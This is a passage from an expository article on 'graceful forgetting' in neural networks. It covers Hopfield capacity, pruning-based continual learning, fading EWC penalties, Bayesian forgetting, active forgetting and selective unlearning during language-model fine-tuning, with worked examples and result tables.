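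When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes a signal of about 1 toward the correct value at each unit. The other patterns contribute random noise, whose variance is roughly the number of patterns divided by *N*. Old patterns have the same signal strength and noise level as new ones, so all the memories become unreliable together as more patterns are stored.

A network of *N* units can store up to about 0.138*N* random patterns, or 138 patterns if it has 1,000 units. At this limit, the noise initially gives only about 0.4% of the units the wrong sign, but wrong units disturb the totals at all the others. Beyond the limit, the errors spread and the network can no longer recall any of its patterns.

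Parisi proposed a remedy in 1986, and *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) analyses it in detail. His rule keeps every weight between −*A* and *A*. Each new pattern pushes a weight up or down by 1/√*N* (the original rule uses a different scale), and any part of a push that would exceed the bound has no effect. New patterns therefore gradually erase old ones. In Parisi's simulations, the network could still recall the last 0.04*N* patterns, or 40 in a network of 1,000 units, however many had come before.

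Lepre shows that the noise is still the same for patterns of every age, but the signal from a pattern now fades as the pattern ages. A looser bound makes the signal fade more slowly but increases the noise. The network can recall the most patterns when the bound, *A*, is about 0.35. If *A* exceeds 0.755, it can't recall even the newest pattern.

Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, describe another remedy, which they credit to Nadal and colleagues in 1986. All the network's weights shrink slightly as new patterns arrive, so the contribution of each old pattern decays geometrically, like the weights of old observations in the random walk. But here the old patterns are still correct, and their contributions decay only because the network can't store them all.

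Continuous learning greatly reduces the capacity of these models. With bounded weights, the network can recall fewer than a third as many patterns as an ordinary Hopfield network at its limit. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) reports a similar reduction in another type of network, with a capacity of about 0.18 compared with 0.9 in a related model without gradual forgetting. Capacity also depends on how the memory is designed. According to *Memory formation in matter* (2018), models in which each connection has several hidden variables can store on the order of *N*/log *N* memories, and old memories fade slowly.

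Zenke and Laborieux warn that the collapse of the Hopfield network is fundamentally different from catastrophic forgetting in networks that learn a series of tasks. Their distinction is more useful than Lepre's description of the two as "closely related". Overwriting old memories prevents a Hopfield network from collapsing, but in a deep network overwriting is the problem. The original Hopfield rule adds up the patterns, so their order doesn't affect the final weights, whereas a deep network forgets because of the order of its data. The Hopfield network is good evidence that something should be discarded when memory is full, but not that a deep network is full when it forgets.

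### The comparison with human memory

Psychologists have made a similar case for human forgetting. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, studied how often words recurred in newspaper headlines and speech to children, and how often the same people emailed Anderson. The longer a word or sender had been absent, the less likely it was to turn up the next day. This decline roughly followed a power function, as does the decline in people's recall over time. Anderson and Schooler argued that human memory makes information available according to the odds that a person will need it.

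A power function gives old information more influence than the halfway update does. If need is proportional to 1/time, something last used ten days ago is a tenth as likely to be needed as something used yesterday. The halfway update would give it about 1/500 as much weight as the item used yesterday.

Richards and Frankland (2017), in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, argued that memory exists to guide decisions, not to preserve the past. On their account, forgetting outdated information makes behaviour more flexible, and forgetting incidental details helps people generalise from one experience to another.

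This evidence has limits as an argument about neural networks. Averaging many exponential declines with different rates can also produce something close to a power function, so a match between two curves doesn't prove that one is an adaptation to the other. Anderson and Schooler's argument is about how easily people can retrieve a memory, and one that is hard to retrieve may still exist. People also keep some memories for life, as Zenke and Laborieux point out, and researchers understand little about how the brain does this while still learning new things quickly.

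Human forgetting is gradual and depends on what people need to remember, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost everything it had learned first. Human memory may therefore be a good model for selective forgetting, but it isn't evidence that the forgetting caused by ordinary sequential training is useful.

### Spare room, outside storage and unknown needs

Even a large model can run out of room for new information. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters holds 2 trillion bits. If it started empty and absorbed a billion bits of new information a day, roughly what a gigabyte of English text contains, it would fill up in about five and a half years. A stream of video or sensor data could fill it much sooner.

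Kumar and colleagues noted in 2023 that large networks typically use only a fraction of their physical capacity to retain information from the data, while much of the rest makes training easier. A model may therefore reach its practical limit well before its theoretical one. But limited capacity can't justify forgetting in models that could have kept the old knowledge, such as the language models that lost the ability to follow instructions while learning a few thousand short answers.

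Cheap storage outside the network doesn't remove the limit on memory, because a model has to find the relevant item before it can use it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the computation needed to search an external memory grows with its size, at a rate that depends on how the memory is organised. If computation per step is limited, so is the amount of memory the model can use, however large the disk. Looking things up also works better for facts than for skills. A model can use a stored interest rate as soon as it finds it, but stored examples of good Spanish don't make it fluent until it trains on them.

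External storage also strengthens the case for forgetting in one respect. If a model can reliably look up an interest rate, there is less reason to store the rate in its weights. The system as a whole can still retrieve the rate after the network forgets it.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows in advance what a model will need. In the one-bit example, replacing A with B was right because the probabilities of the two questions were given. Developers usually have to guess these probabilities from the past, and rules for what to keep based on recent or frequent use can fail badly when rare events have serious consequences.

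Suppose a monitoring model has room for only one of two skills. One is a routine check that saves $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. The other is recognising a fault that occurs about once in ten years, which saves $100,000 each time, or $10,000 a year on average. The rare skill is worth more, but a rule that kept the most frequently used skill would discard it. Maximising average reward would keep the rare skill if the reward included the cost of the fault, whereas maximising accuracy would give the fault no more weight than any other prediction.

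Developers who keep the original data can retrain the model if they wrongly guessed that it would no longer need a skill. This works if they would notice the missing skill in time, but it is little help if a machine breaks before they discover that the model can no longer recognise a fault.

Ordinary gradient descent does not estimate how useful each weight or stored example will be later. A training method needs some estimate of this to choose what to forget when memory is limited and the world changes.

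## Graceful forgetting by pruning a network

A neuron's activity gives a rough estimate of how useful it is. If a neuron hardly responds to any example of a task, the network can probably do that task without it. Pruning removes such neurons, or single weights, and frees their capacity for other tasks. *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning* (Golkar, Kagan and Cho, 2019) builds a training method on this idea. It defines graceful forgetting as accepting a small, controlled loss of performance on an old task if that frees capacity and prevents larger, uncontrolled losses later.

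### Earlier uses of the idea

The term "graceful forgetting" was about a year old by then. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) used it in *Progress & Compress* for a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in which the penalties protecting old tasks fade. They argued that a network of fixed size has to forget older tasks to make space for newer ones. *A Deep Learning Framework for Lifelong Machine Learning* (Ling and Bohn, 2021) credits the term to another 2018 paper, by Aljundi and colleagues.

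The idea goes back to memory models of the 1980s, such as Parisi's Hopfield network with bounded weights. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* calls these models "palimpsests", after manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and wrote over. *A palimpsest memory based on an incremental Bayesian learning rule* describes a later example, from 2000.

Researchers also apply the term to people. *Graceful forgetting* (de Cheveigné, 2025) compares human memory to a diary with a limit of 1,000 words. The writer has to rewrite it every day, condensing old entries to make room for new ones.

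### How the method works

Golkar and colleagues used neurons that add up their inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network on the first task with an L1 penalty, which adds α Σ|*w*| to the loss. This pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so weights that do little for the task end up close to zero.
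2. Run the task's data through the network and average each neuron's activity. Neurons whose average exceeds a threshold θ count as active.
3. Freeze the weights between active neurons, and set every weight that leads from an inactive neuron to an active one to zero.
4. Give all weights that lead into inactive neurons new random values, and train only these on the next task. Then repeat the process, adding the neurons that the new task uses to the active ones.

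At a threshold of zero, only neurons that never respond count as inactive, and removing them doesn't change the network's output. A higher threshold also removes neurons that respond weakly or rarely, which frees more weights but may lower accuracy.

After pruning, training on new tasks can't change the network's outputs on the old one. The first layer's active neurons receive the same pixels through the same frozen weights, so they respond to an old image exactly as before. Active neurons in the next layer receive signals only from these neurons, again through frozen weights, so their activity doesn't change either. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, up to the old task's output. (The constant that each active neuron adds to its inputs must also stay fixed.)

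New neurons never send signals to old ones, but they can still receive signals from them, so a new task can use features the network has already learned.

Suppose two neighbouring layers have 100 neurons each, with 10,000 weights between them. The table shows what happens to these weights if the first task keeps 40 or 25 neurons active in each layer.

| Weights | 40 active per layer | 25 active per layer |
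|---|---|---|
| Active to active: frozen | 1,600 | 625 |
| Inactive to active: set to zero | 2,400 | 1,875 |
| Any neuron to inactive: free | 6,000 | 7,500 |

Pruning harder frees another 1,500 weights. The guarantee requires setting some weights to zero, and neither task can use those weights. If the first task keeps 40 neurons per layer and the next task takes 20 more, 4,000 weights remain free for a third task.

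### How much accuracy to give up

The developer decides how much accuracy to give up by choosing a margin *m*. Golkar and colleagues first train versions of the network with different penalty strengths and learning rates, and note the best accuracy on held-out data. They keep every version within *m* of that best result and raise each one's threshold as far as the margin allows. They then choose the version with the fewest active neurons.

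For example, if the best accuracy were 80% and the margin two percentage points, they would accept the smallest network that scored at least 78%. Their margins were generally between 0.05% and 2%. The developer can measure this loss of accuracy before moving on to the next task, and later training does not add to it. EWC does not guarantee this.

### Ten digit tasks and a series of photographs

Golkar and colleagues first tested the method on ten tasks, each using the MNIST digits with their pixels scrambled in a different way. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, and the margin was 0.05%.

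| Method | Average accuracy on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Training on a single task only | 98.48% |
| Pruning | 98.42% |
| Superposition (Cheung and colleagues) | 97.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 97.2% |
| EWC | 97.0% |

EWC made almost twice as many errors as pruning. After all ten tasks, 82% of the neurons in the first hidden layer and 60% of those in the second were still free. Tasks after the first used few new neurons in the first layer, so they must have reused most of its features. In the second layer, each task needed about 4% of the neurons for itself, so the network could learn about 25 tasks before that layer was full.

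Each task uses its own neurons in the last hidden layer, so the network needs a label saying which task each image belongs to. In this setting, called task-incremental learning, training a separate small network for each task also prevents forgetting. The comparison doesn't include such networks, so it shows that pruning beats weight penalties but not how much the tasks gain by sharing a network.

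Golkar and colleagues also trained a small network on the first six tasks of a harder sequence, which began with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and continued with groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Each task had its own output layer. With a margin of 1%, the network ran out of free neurons after the fourth task, and its accuracy on later tasks fell sharply. With a margin of 2%, it had free neurons until the last task and stayed highly accurate throughout. This is their best evidence for graceful forgetting, because giving up slightly more accuracy on each task prevented a much larger loss of accuracy on later ones.

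In another run, they pruned with a margin of 4% and then retrained the surviving weights on the same task for 20 passes. The first task lost virtually nothing, and the later tasks did better than without this retraining. Much of the earlier loss therefore seems to have come from not retraining the surviving weights, rather than from having too few neurons.

They also trained a much wider network on CIFAR-10 and nine of the CIFAR-100 tasks, with one output layer for all of them. Pruning lowered its accuracy on the first task by less than 2%, and that accuracy didn't fall afterwards. The first layer added no features after the second task, while the fourth kept adding them until the end. By the eighth task, more than 85% of the last hidden layer was in use, and new tasks reached lower accuracy than they did in joint training or in separate networks. After the tenth task, the network could learn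 nothing more.

The method's main weakness is that it compresses each task only once, right after learning it. De Cheveigné's diarist condenses old entries whenever new ones need the space, but Golkar and colleagues' network can't compress its first task further to make room for an eleventh.

### Compressing and growing

One can enlarge a network when it fills up. *Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning* (Hung, Tu and colleagues, 2019) combines this with pruning. The method removes single weights instead of whole neurons. It prunes a small share of a task's weights, retrains the rest, and repeats both steps for as long as the network meets an accuracy goal. It then freezes the remaining weights.

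For a new task, the method trains the released weights together with a mask that selects which old weights to reuse unchanged. The mask is 1 for each old weight the new task uses and 0 for the rest. Because a choice between 1 and 0 has no useful gradient, gradient descent instead adjusts a number for each old weight, and the mask is 1 where that number exceeds a threshold. If accuracy on the new task is still below the target, the method adds new weights. Old tasks keep using only their own weights, so their outputs stay exactly the same.

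Hung and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each. PackNet, an earlier method, also prunes and freezes weights, but it makes every new task use all the old weights and never enlarges the network.

| Method | Average accuracy | Weights, relative to one network |
|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 67.5% | 1 |
| PackNet with growth | 77.1% | 2 |
| Compacting, picking and growing | 80.9% | 1.5 (0.41 still free) |
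| A separate network for each task | 78.8% | 20 |

PackNet averaged 73.6% on the first ten tasks and 61.4% on the last ten. The later tasks were only slightly harder (the separate networks' average fell from 80.6% to 76.9%), so most of PackNet's decline probably came from a lack of free weights. Letting each new task use only some of the old weights also helped. Hung and colleagues explain that if a new task has to use all the old weights, these fixed weights eventually outnumber the trainable ones and slow down learning.

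The accuracy goal works much like Golkar and colleagues' margin. When Hung and colleagues raised the goal, average accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.7%, but the network ran out of free weights. The 0.8-point gain therefore used more than a quarter of the enlarged network. The figures in the table leave out the masks and the extra output layers. With these included, the network was 2.16 times its original size, still far smaller than 20 separate networks.

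A developer can postpone choosing what to forget by enlarging the network. Once the network can't grow any further, the developer has to free some of the weights used for an old task.

### Dropping whole tasks

Hung and colleagues left the deletion of tasks to future work. Their masks record which old weights each task uses, so a developer could tell which weights are safe to release. But any weight that a later task also uses would have to stay, so deleting an early task might free few weights.

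Ling and Bohn (2019), in *A Conceptual Framework for Lifelong Learning*, proposed a milder option of lowering the accuracy an old task must reach, for instance from 95% to 70%, and pruning the network again. This would let a network compress old tasks repeatedly, but they didn't test it. They also warned that later tasks may depend on the pruned neurons and lose some accuracy.

Ling and Bohn (2021) tested the effect of removing all protection from an old task. They trained a small network to recognise the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, one after another, adding 25 new neurons per layer for each digit. For the digit 3, they added only one neuron per layer. They trained the network on the 3 for ten passes with all old weights frozen, then unfroze the weights for the 0 and trained for ten more.

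The network quickly got better at recognizing the 3 once those weights could change. It slowly got worse at recognizing the 0, and the 1 and 2 were less affected. When Ling and Bohn unfroze the weights for all three old digits, the network learned the 3 even faster, and the forgetting spread over more tasks. They chose an extreme shortage of neurons to make the effect visible, so the experiment shows that giving up an old task can help a new one, but not how often this would be necessary in a real network.

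Li and Zeng (2023), in *Complementary Learning Subnetworks for Parameter-Efficient Class-Incremental Learning*, deleted tasks from a network that classified inputs among all the classes it had learned. Their method stores a small set of numbers for each class to protect what the network has learned about it. In one experiment, they trained the network on CIFAR-100 in five tasks and discarded the stored numbers for the first task, the second, or both.

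Li and Zeng report that average accuracy rose from 78.94% to 80.25% when they dropped the first task. But the second average excludes that task, on which the network had scored below average. The table compares the same remaining tasks in both cases.

| Dropped | Remaining tasks, nothing dropped | Remaining tasks, after the deletion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 79.34% | 80.25% | 0.91 points |
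| Task 2 | 79.44% | 79.45% | 0.01 points |
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 80.13% | 82.28% | 2.15 points |

Even these gains may come from an easier classification problem rather than freed capacity. Each task has 20 classes, so a network that no longer recognises two of the five tasks effectively chooses among 60 classes instead of 100. To separate the two effects, one could keep all five tasks in the network but ignore its outputs for the first two tasks' classes when testing it on the other three.

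### What pruning forgets first

A small drop in average accuracy can hide much larger losses on particular classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by more or less than the overall average.

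| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

At the paper's significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance, so the result for 30% pruning means little. The counts for heavier pruning are well above 50. Some classes did better than average after pruning, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

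Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. These images were hard even for an unpruned network, which got only about 40% of them right. Eighty-five people examined a sample and judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also found the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning therefore makes a network forget some bad labels, which does little harm.

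Forgetting rare classes is more serious when the classes are diseases. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks that classify chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The most common label in the X-ray data had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With all four pruning methods, accuracy on rarer classes generally fell earlier and further than on common ones.

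Two of these methods pruned the network before it trained on the medical images, so their results show poor learning rather than forgetting. The other two removed weights from fully trained networks without retraining them, so those networks did forget. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network develops many overlapping features for common diseases but only a few for rare ones, so the same amount of pruning is more likely to remove a feature needed to recognize a rare disease. They did not test this explanation directly.

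Golkar and colleagues' method could be especially prone to this problem because it ranks neurons by their average activity. For example, a neuron that responds with a strength of 2 to a class making up 1% of the images, and not at all to the rest, has an average activity of 0.02. A neuron that responds to every image with a strength of 0.1 has an average of 0.1. A threshold of 0.05 would remove the first neuron and keep the second, even if the second contributes little to any answer.

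The accuracy margin wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A network that forgets a class making up 1% of the data loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy, which is within the margins used for the photographs. MNIST and CIFAR have roughly the same number of images in each class, so Golkar and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal the problem. A developer could apply the margin to each class separately, although this would free fewer neurons. Separate margins would matter for the monitoring model that needs to recognise a fault seen once in ten years.

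### Large language models

No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests Golkar and colleagues' method on a large language model. According to *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025), existing methods of graceful forgetting either can't be applied to fine-tuning such models or are much less effective when they are.

One obstacle is that language models normalise the signals in a layer using all its units together, so activity in units trained for a new task would rescale the signals from the old ones. The old task's outputs would then change even if the old units' weights stayed frozen. To guarantee that those outputs stay the same, a developer would have to normalise each task's units separately. The benefit is also uncertain, since it is unclear how often large models run out of capacity for new tasks.

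Pruning does have a use in language models, but it is to limit forgetting. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) prune the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, treating a change that is large relative to the original weight as a sign of likely forgetting. On eight datasets, this limited forgetting to 0.25% with almost no loss of accuracy on the new tasks.

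## Graceful forgetting by loosening the hold of old tasks

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't remove neurons or weights, so freeing capacity means weakening its penalties on changing weights. If none of these penalties expires, the weights that many tasks share become steadily harder to change, until the network can't learn a new task that needs them.

An example with a single weight shows how fast this happens. Suppose every task's loss has the same curvature but is lowest at a different value of the weight. Training on the second task moves the weight halfway to that task's best value, because the new loss and the first task's penalty are equally strong. On the eleventh task, ten penalties oppose the new loss, so the weight moves 1/11 of the way. On the 101st, it moves about 1% of the way.

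### Penalties that fade

Schwarz and colleagues addressed this with online EWC, which stores one importance value per weight for all earlier tasks together. After each task, it updates that value:

stored importance = γ × old stored importance + importance for the new task

The factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, also multiplies the stored importance in the penalty during training on the next task. Each later task therefore multiplies an old task's share by γ. The table applies this rule to the single weight.

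| γ | Movement towards the 2nd task's value | Towards the 11th | Towards the 101st | Importance left to a task ten steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | 50% | 9% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 15% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

With γ below 1, the stored importance levels off, so the weight never becomes immovable. When γ is 0.5, the rule becomes the halfway update that suited the drifting signal. Fading a penalty only allows later tasks to change the weight, so the old skill survives if none of them does.

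Merging the penalties adds an approximation, because the merged penalty ties the weights to their values after the latest task, not to the values that worked best for each old task. Schwarz and colleagues expected this to weaken the memory of the oldest tasks. In a test with a very small network and five tasks of scrambled digits, ordinary EWC did retain the first task better than the merged version.

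### Progress and Compress

Even a faded penalty restricts the network while it learns a new task. Schwarz and colleagues' full method, Progress and Compress, avoids this by using two fixed-size networks, an "active column" and a "knowledge base", and alternating between two phases.

In the progress phase, the active column learns the new task without any penalty. The knowledge base stays frozen, but the column can use its features through extra connections. In the compress phase, the column stays frozen and acts as a teacher, while the knowledge base minimises

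KL(active column ‖ knowledge base) + ½ Σ γFᵢ(θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²

The first term distils the new skill into the knowledge base by training it to match the column's predictions. The second is the fading penalty, where Fᵢ is the stored importance of weight *i* and θ\*ᵢ is its value before this phase. The column can then restart with random weights for the next task.

The column learned new tasks much better than a network under a penalty. Schwarz and colleagues measured scores on new Atari games as a percentage of the score of a network trained on the new game alone. After one to five earlier games, a restarted column reached 125% to 129%, ordinary EWC 50% to 55%, and online EWC 49% to 57%. They attribute EWC's poor results to accumulated penalties. But EWC did as badly after one earlier game as after five, so a single penalty must have been enough to limit its learning.

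The knowledge base still has to absorb what the column learned. The next table shows how well it did on 50 alphabets of handwritten characters, learned one after another in up to five rounds.

| Method | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.2 million |
| EWC with separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.95 | 70.0% | 79.2% | 0.4 million |
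| Progress and Compress, γ = 0.99 | 70.3% | 82.8% | 0.7 million |
| A separate network for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

The merged penalty did at least as well as 50 separate ones and used a small fraction of the memory. It's less clear that fading helped. Schwarz and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.7 to 0.99 but not 1, so the results don't separate the effect of fading from that of merging. Old tasks also fade slowly at the values they chose. At the end of the first round, the first alphabet still had 8% of its original importance with γ at 0.95, and 61% with γ at 0.99.

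In the Atari experiments, the agent returned to each game several times. Schwarz and colleagues found that faster fading, set by a lower γ, could raise overall performance because the network had more freedom to improve at each return.

### Weights with their own uncertainty

Online EWC needs to know when one task ends and the next begins. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, remove this requirement by giving each weight an error bar. The network stores a mean μ and a variance σ² for every weight, and each training step changes the mean by

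−σ² × slope + [σ² / (*N*σ₀²)] × (μ₀ − μ)

The first term is a gradient step with σ² as the learning rate, so the network changes uncertain weights quickly and well-established ones slowly. The second pulls the mean back towards μ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance before any data. *N* sets the length of the memory.

The second term comes from an attempt to make the weights reflect only the last *N* datasets. Bayes' rule can do this by multiplying in the likelihood of the newest dataset and dividing out that of the dataset that has just become too old. But the network no longer has the old dataset, so Bonnet and colleagues assume that all the datasets in memory contributed equally, and remove 1/*N* of the accumulated evidence. If we measure the evidence about a weight by 1/σ² − 1/σ₀², then for small updates their rule amounts to

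new evidence = (1 − 1/*N*) × old evidence + curvature of the new loss

This is online EWC's rule with γ = 1 − 1/*N*. A memory of five datasets corresponds to γ = 0.8, and a memory of 20 corresponds to γ = 0.95. Old data therefore fade gradually rather than dropping out all at once after *N* steps. The method works on a continuous stream because each small batch can count as a dataset.

Without the forgetting term, the variance keeps shrinking. If the curvature and the initial variance are both 1, a weight's variance after 200 datasets is about 1/200, and so is its learning rate. With the term and *N* = 5, the variance levels off at 1/6, so the weight is about 33 times as easy to change.

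Bonnet and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks of scrambled digits, using a network with only 50 hidden units and a memory of about five tasks. After all 200, it averaged 91.3% on tasks within that memory, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for synaptic intelligence, both of which were given the task boundaries. A similar Bayesian method without forgetting gradually lost its ability to learn, which Bonnet and colleagues call "catastrophic remembering", and its accuracy on new tasks fell to about 70%.

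The best memory length depended on network size. Narrow networks did best on the latest five tasks when their memory covered about five tasks, while a wider network benefited from a memory of 20 or more. This fits the argument that limited capacity is a reason to forget.

Forgetting also helped when the data never changed. Bonnet and colleagues trained networks on the same digits for 1,000 passes and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could distinguish digits from unfamiliar images. The method without forgetting lost this ability, while their method, which includes forgetting, kept it almost perfectly. A Bayesian learner that treats every pass as new evidence counts the same images a thousand times and becomes far too certain. Forgetting limits this error, although counting each image only once would be more direct.

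The method has to sample the weights several times for each prediction, which could take a lot of computation in very large networks. The experiments used small networks.

### When old knowledge gets in the way

Fading addresses the problem of having too much old knowledge, but specific pieces of that knowledge can also make a new task harder to learn. Negative transfer occurs when a task is harder to learn from the old weights than from random ones.

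For example, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, trained a network to estimate the properties of a simulated universe from how its matter clumps at different scales. The network first learned from 22,000 simulations of the standard model of cosmology, then from far fewer simulations of universes with extra physics, such as neutrinos with mass. Lee (2026), in *AI Learned How the Universe Works*, reported on the study when it appeared in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* in June 2026.

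Pre-training usually helped a lot. In some cases, the network needed almost ten times fewer new simulations to reach the same total error. But with a measure of clumping that is especially sensitive to neutrino mass, pre-training worsened the estimates of neutrino mass and of σ₈, which describes how strongly matter clumps overall. They worsened most when the network had few new simulations to learn from.

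Neutrinos with mass and a lower σ₈ both reduce clumping at small scales. All the universes in pre-training had massless neutrinos, so the network learned to treat small-scale clumping as evidence about σ₈ and then had to unlearn this. Krishnaraj and colleagues found that a network fine-tuned on 50 of the new simulations used the small-scale signal to estimate neutrino mass. Its estimate of σ₈ relied more on large scales, and its response to small scales had reversed.

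Perfect retention generally gave the worst results. When the researchers froze the pre-trained weights and trained a new network on the resulting features, the total error was higher than without pre-training, except with very few simulations. The best design let all the weights change and included a spare output during pre-training, which the network could later use for the new quantity.

The network needed to forget one association, between small-scale clumping and σ₈, and keep most of what else it had learned. Even with the more sensitive measure, pre-training lowered the total error across all the quantities. Forgetting the whole first task would have removed that association but also lost this benefit.

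### Active forgetting

*AFEC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to weaken old knowledge when it conflicts with a new task. The paper measured negative transfer on sequences of eight Atari games in three different orders. Networks that started each game with the weights from earlier games scored 54%, 31% and 41% lower on average than networks that started with random weights. A penalty that keeps the weights close to their old values makes such a bad start even harder to overcome.

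Active forgetting replaces p(θ | A), the starting point of EWC, with a mixture:

p(θ | A)^(1−β) × p(θ)^β, rescaled so that it adds up to one

Here p(θ) is what the learner assumed about the weights before it saw any data, and β is the forgetting factor. At β = 0 the learner keeps everything about A, and at β = 1 it forgets everything. Since p(θ | A) is proportional to p(A | θ) × p(θ), the mixture amounts to giving A's data a weight of 1 − β.

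Ideally, β would be the value that makes the new task's data most probable. This value is too hard to compute for a neural network, so Wang and colleagues try several values and keep the best.

After the learner also sees task B, the logarithm of its belief about the weights is, apart from a constant,

(1 − β) × [log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A)] + β × log p(θ | B)

EWC maximises the bracketed expression. The last term represents the posterior given only B's data. Wang and colleagues estimate it by training a second set of weights on B alone. They then train the main network with two penalties, one pulling each weight towards its old value and the other towards its value in the second set. The strength of the second penalty is proportional to β/(1 − β). Afterwards they discard the second set, so the network doesn't grow.

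In the earlier example with two weights, EWC left the first weight at 0.5, with an error of 0.5 on each task. With β = ½, the second penalty pulls that weight closer to B's solution, to ⅓. The error on B falls to 0.33, and the error on A rises to 0.67. Ordinary EWC with a penalty half as strong would give the same result. Any further advantage of active forgetting must come from the more complicated losses of deep networks, where training on B alone may find a solution that penalised training would miss.

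The method did have an advantage in deep networks. The table shows average accuracy on all tasks after training on the last one for three series of small photographs.

| Series | Transfer from earlier tasks | EWC | Progress and Compress | Active forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, grouped by meaning | Most negative | 51.7% | 52.9% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100, grouped at random | In between | 69.2% | 70.2% | 72.3% |
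| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | Most positive | 77.8% | 78.3% | 81.3% |

Progress and Compress also trains an extra network on each task, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Active forgetting beat EWC by smaller margins on larger photographs, for example by 1.6 points on 100 classes of ImageNet.

Relief from negative transfer may not explain active forgetting's gains. If it did, the gains should be largest where transfer was most negative, but active forgetting beat EWC by similar margins in the three series (3.5, 3.1 and 3.5 points). On Atari, it improved the learning of new games by 35%, 51% and 28% over EWC. The largest improvement came in the order of games with the mildest negative transfer, though three orders are too few to settle the matter.

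The name "active forgetting" may also be misleading. In the photograph series, Wang and colleagues found that later training harmed performance on old tasks about as much as it did with EWC, so the benefit came from learning new tasks better. This is possible because the method keeps the penalty for the old tasks at full strength and adds a pull towards a good solution for the new one.

### Choosing what a language model should forget

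A developer who fine-tunes a language model usually has neither its pretraining data nor a list of the tasks it has learned. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* therefore uses the model's own answers to represent what it has learned. The developer picks a subject for the model to forget, such as dentistry, and collects the model's answers to questions about it.

The method then scores each answer by how much it seems to conflict with the target task. It first fine-tunes the model on the target task to find good weights θ\* for it. For each answer, it calculates where one training step on that answer would move the original weights θ:

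conflict score = ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − α × slopeᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information for the target task, and α is the size of the step. Suppose a model has one weight, its value is 0, the best value for the target task is 1, and F is 1. An answer that would push the weight to −0.1 scores 0.605, while one that would push it to 0.1 scores 0.405. The method selects the answers with the highest scores.

Finally, it fine-tunes the original model again. After every seven examples of the target task, it unlearns one selected answer by gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step and makes that answer less likely. The unlearning steps have 5% or 10% of the normal strength.

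The experiments covered five subjects and two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy when the candidates for forgetting came from all four of the other subjects.

| Task learned | 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 1B, with forgetting | 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 8B, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 19.7% | 21.1% | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| Elementary science | 43.0% | 45.4% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
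| Judging sentiment | 49.6% | 50.6% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Dentistry | 36.9% | 37.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Psychology | 46.4% | 50.1% | 80.0% | 81.3% |

The average gain was about 2 points in both models. If forgetting helped by freeing capacity, the larger model should have gained less, so reduced conflict is a more likely explanation. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Forgetting material from a single subject was less reliable than forgetting material from all four. For example, the smaller model got worse at dentistry when it unlearned science or psychology.

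Timing mattered more than the choice of answers. When the smaller model unlearned everything before fine-tuning, its accuracy in elementary science fell by 74% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Unlearning at random moments also hurt in most cases. Selecting the answers with the lowest conflict scores gave more erratic results and a lower average, but it didn't always hurt, so the paper treats the score as a heuristic.

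The sacrificed subjects were seldom forgotten gracefully, in Golkar and colleagues' sense of a small, controlled loss. In about half of the combinations, accuracy on the forgotten subject fell by nearly 100%. Some of this drop occurred because models stopped answering in the required format. When models learned mathematics, where answers are numbers, while unlearning a multiple-choice subject, they often reasoned sensibly about other multiple-choice questions but never chose an option.

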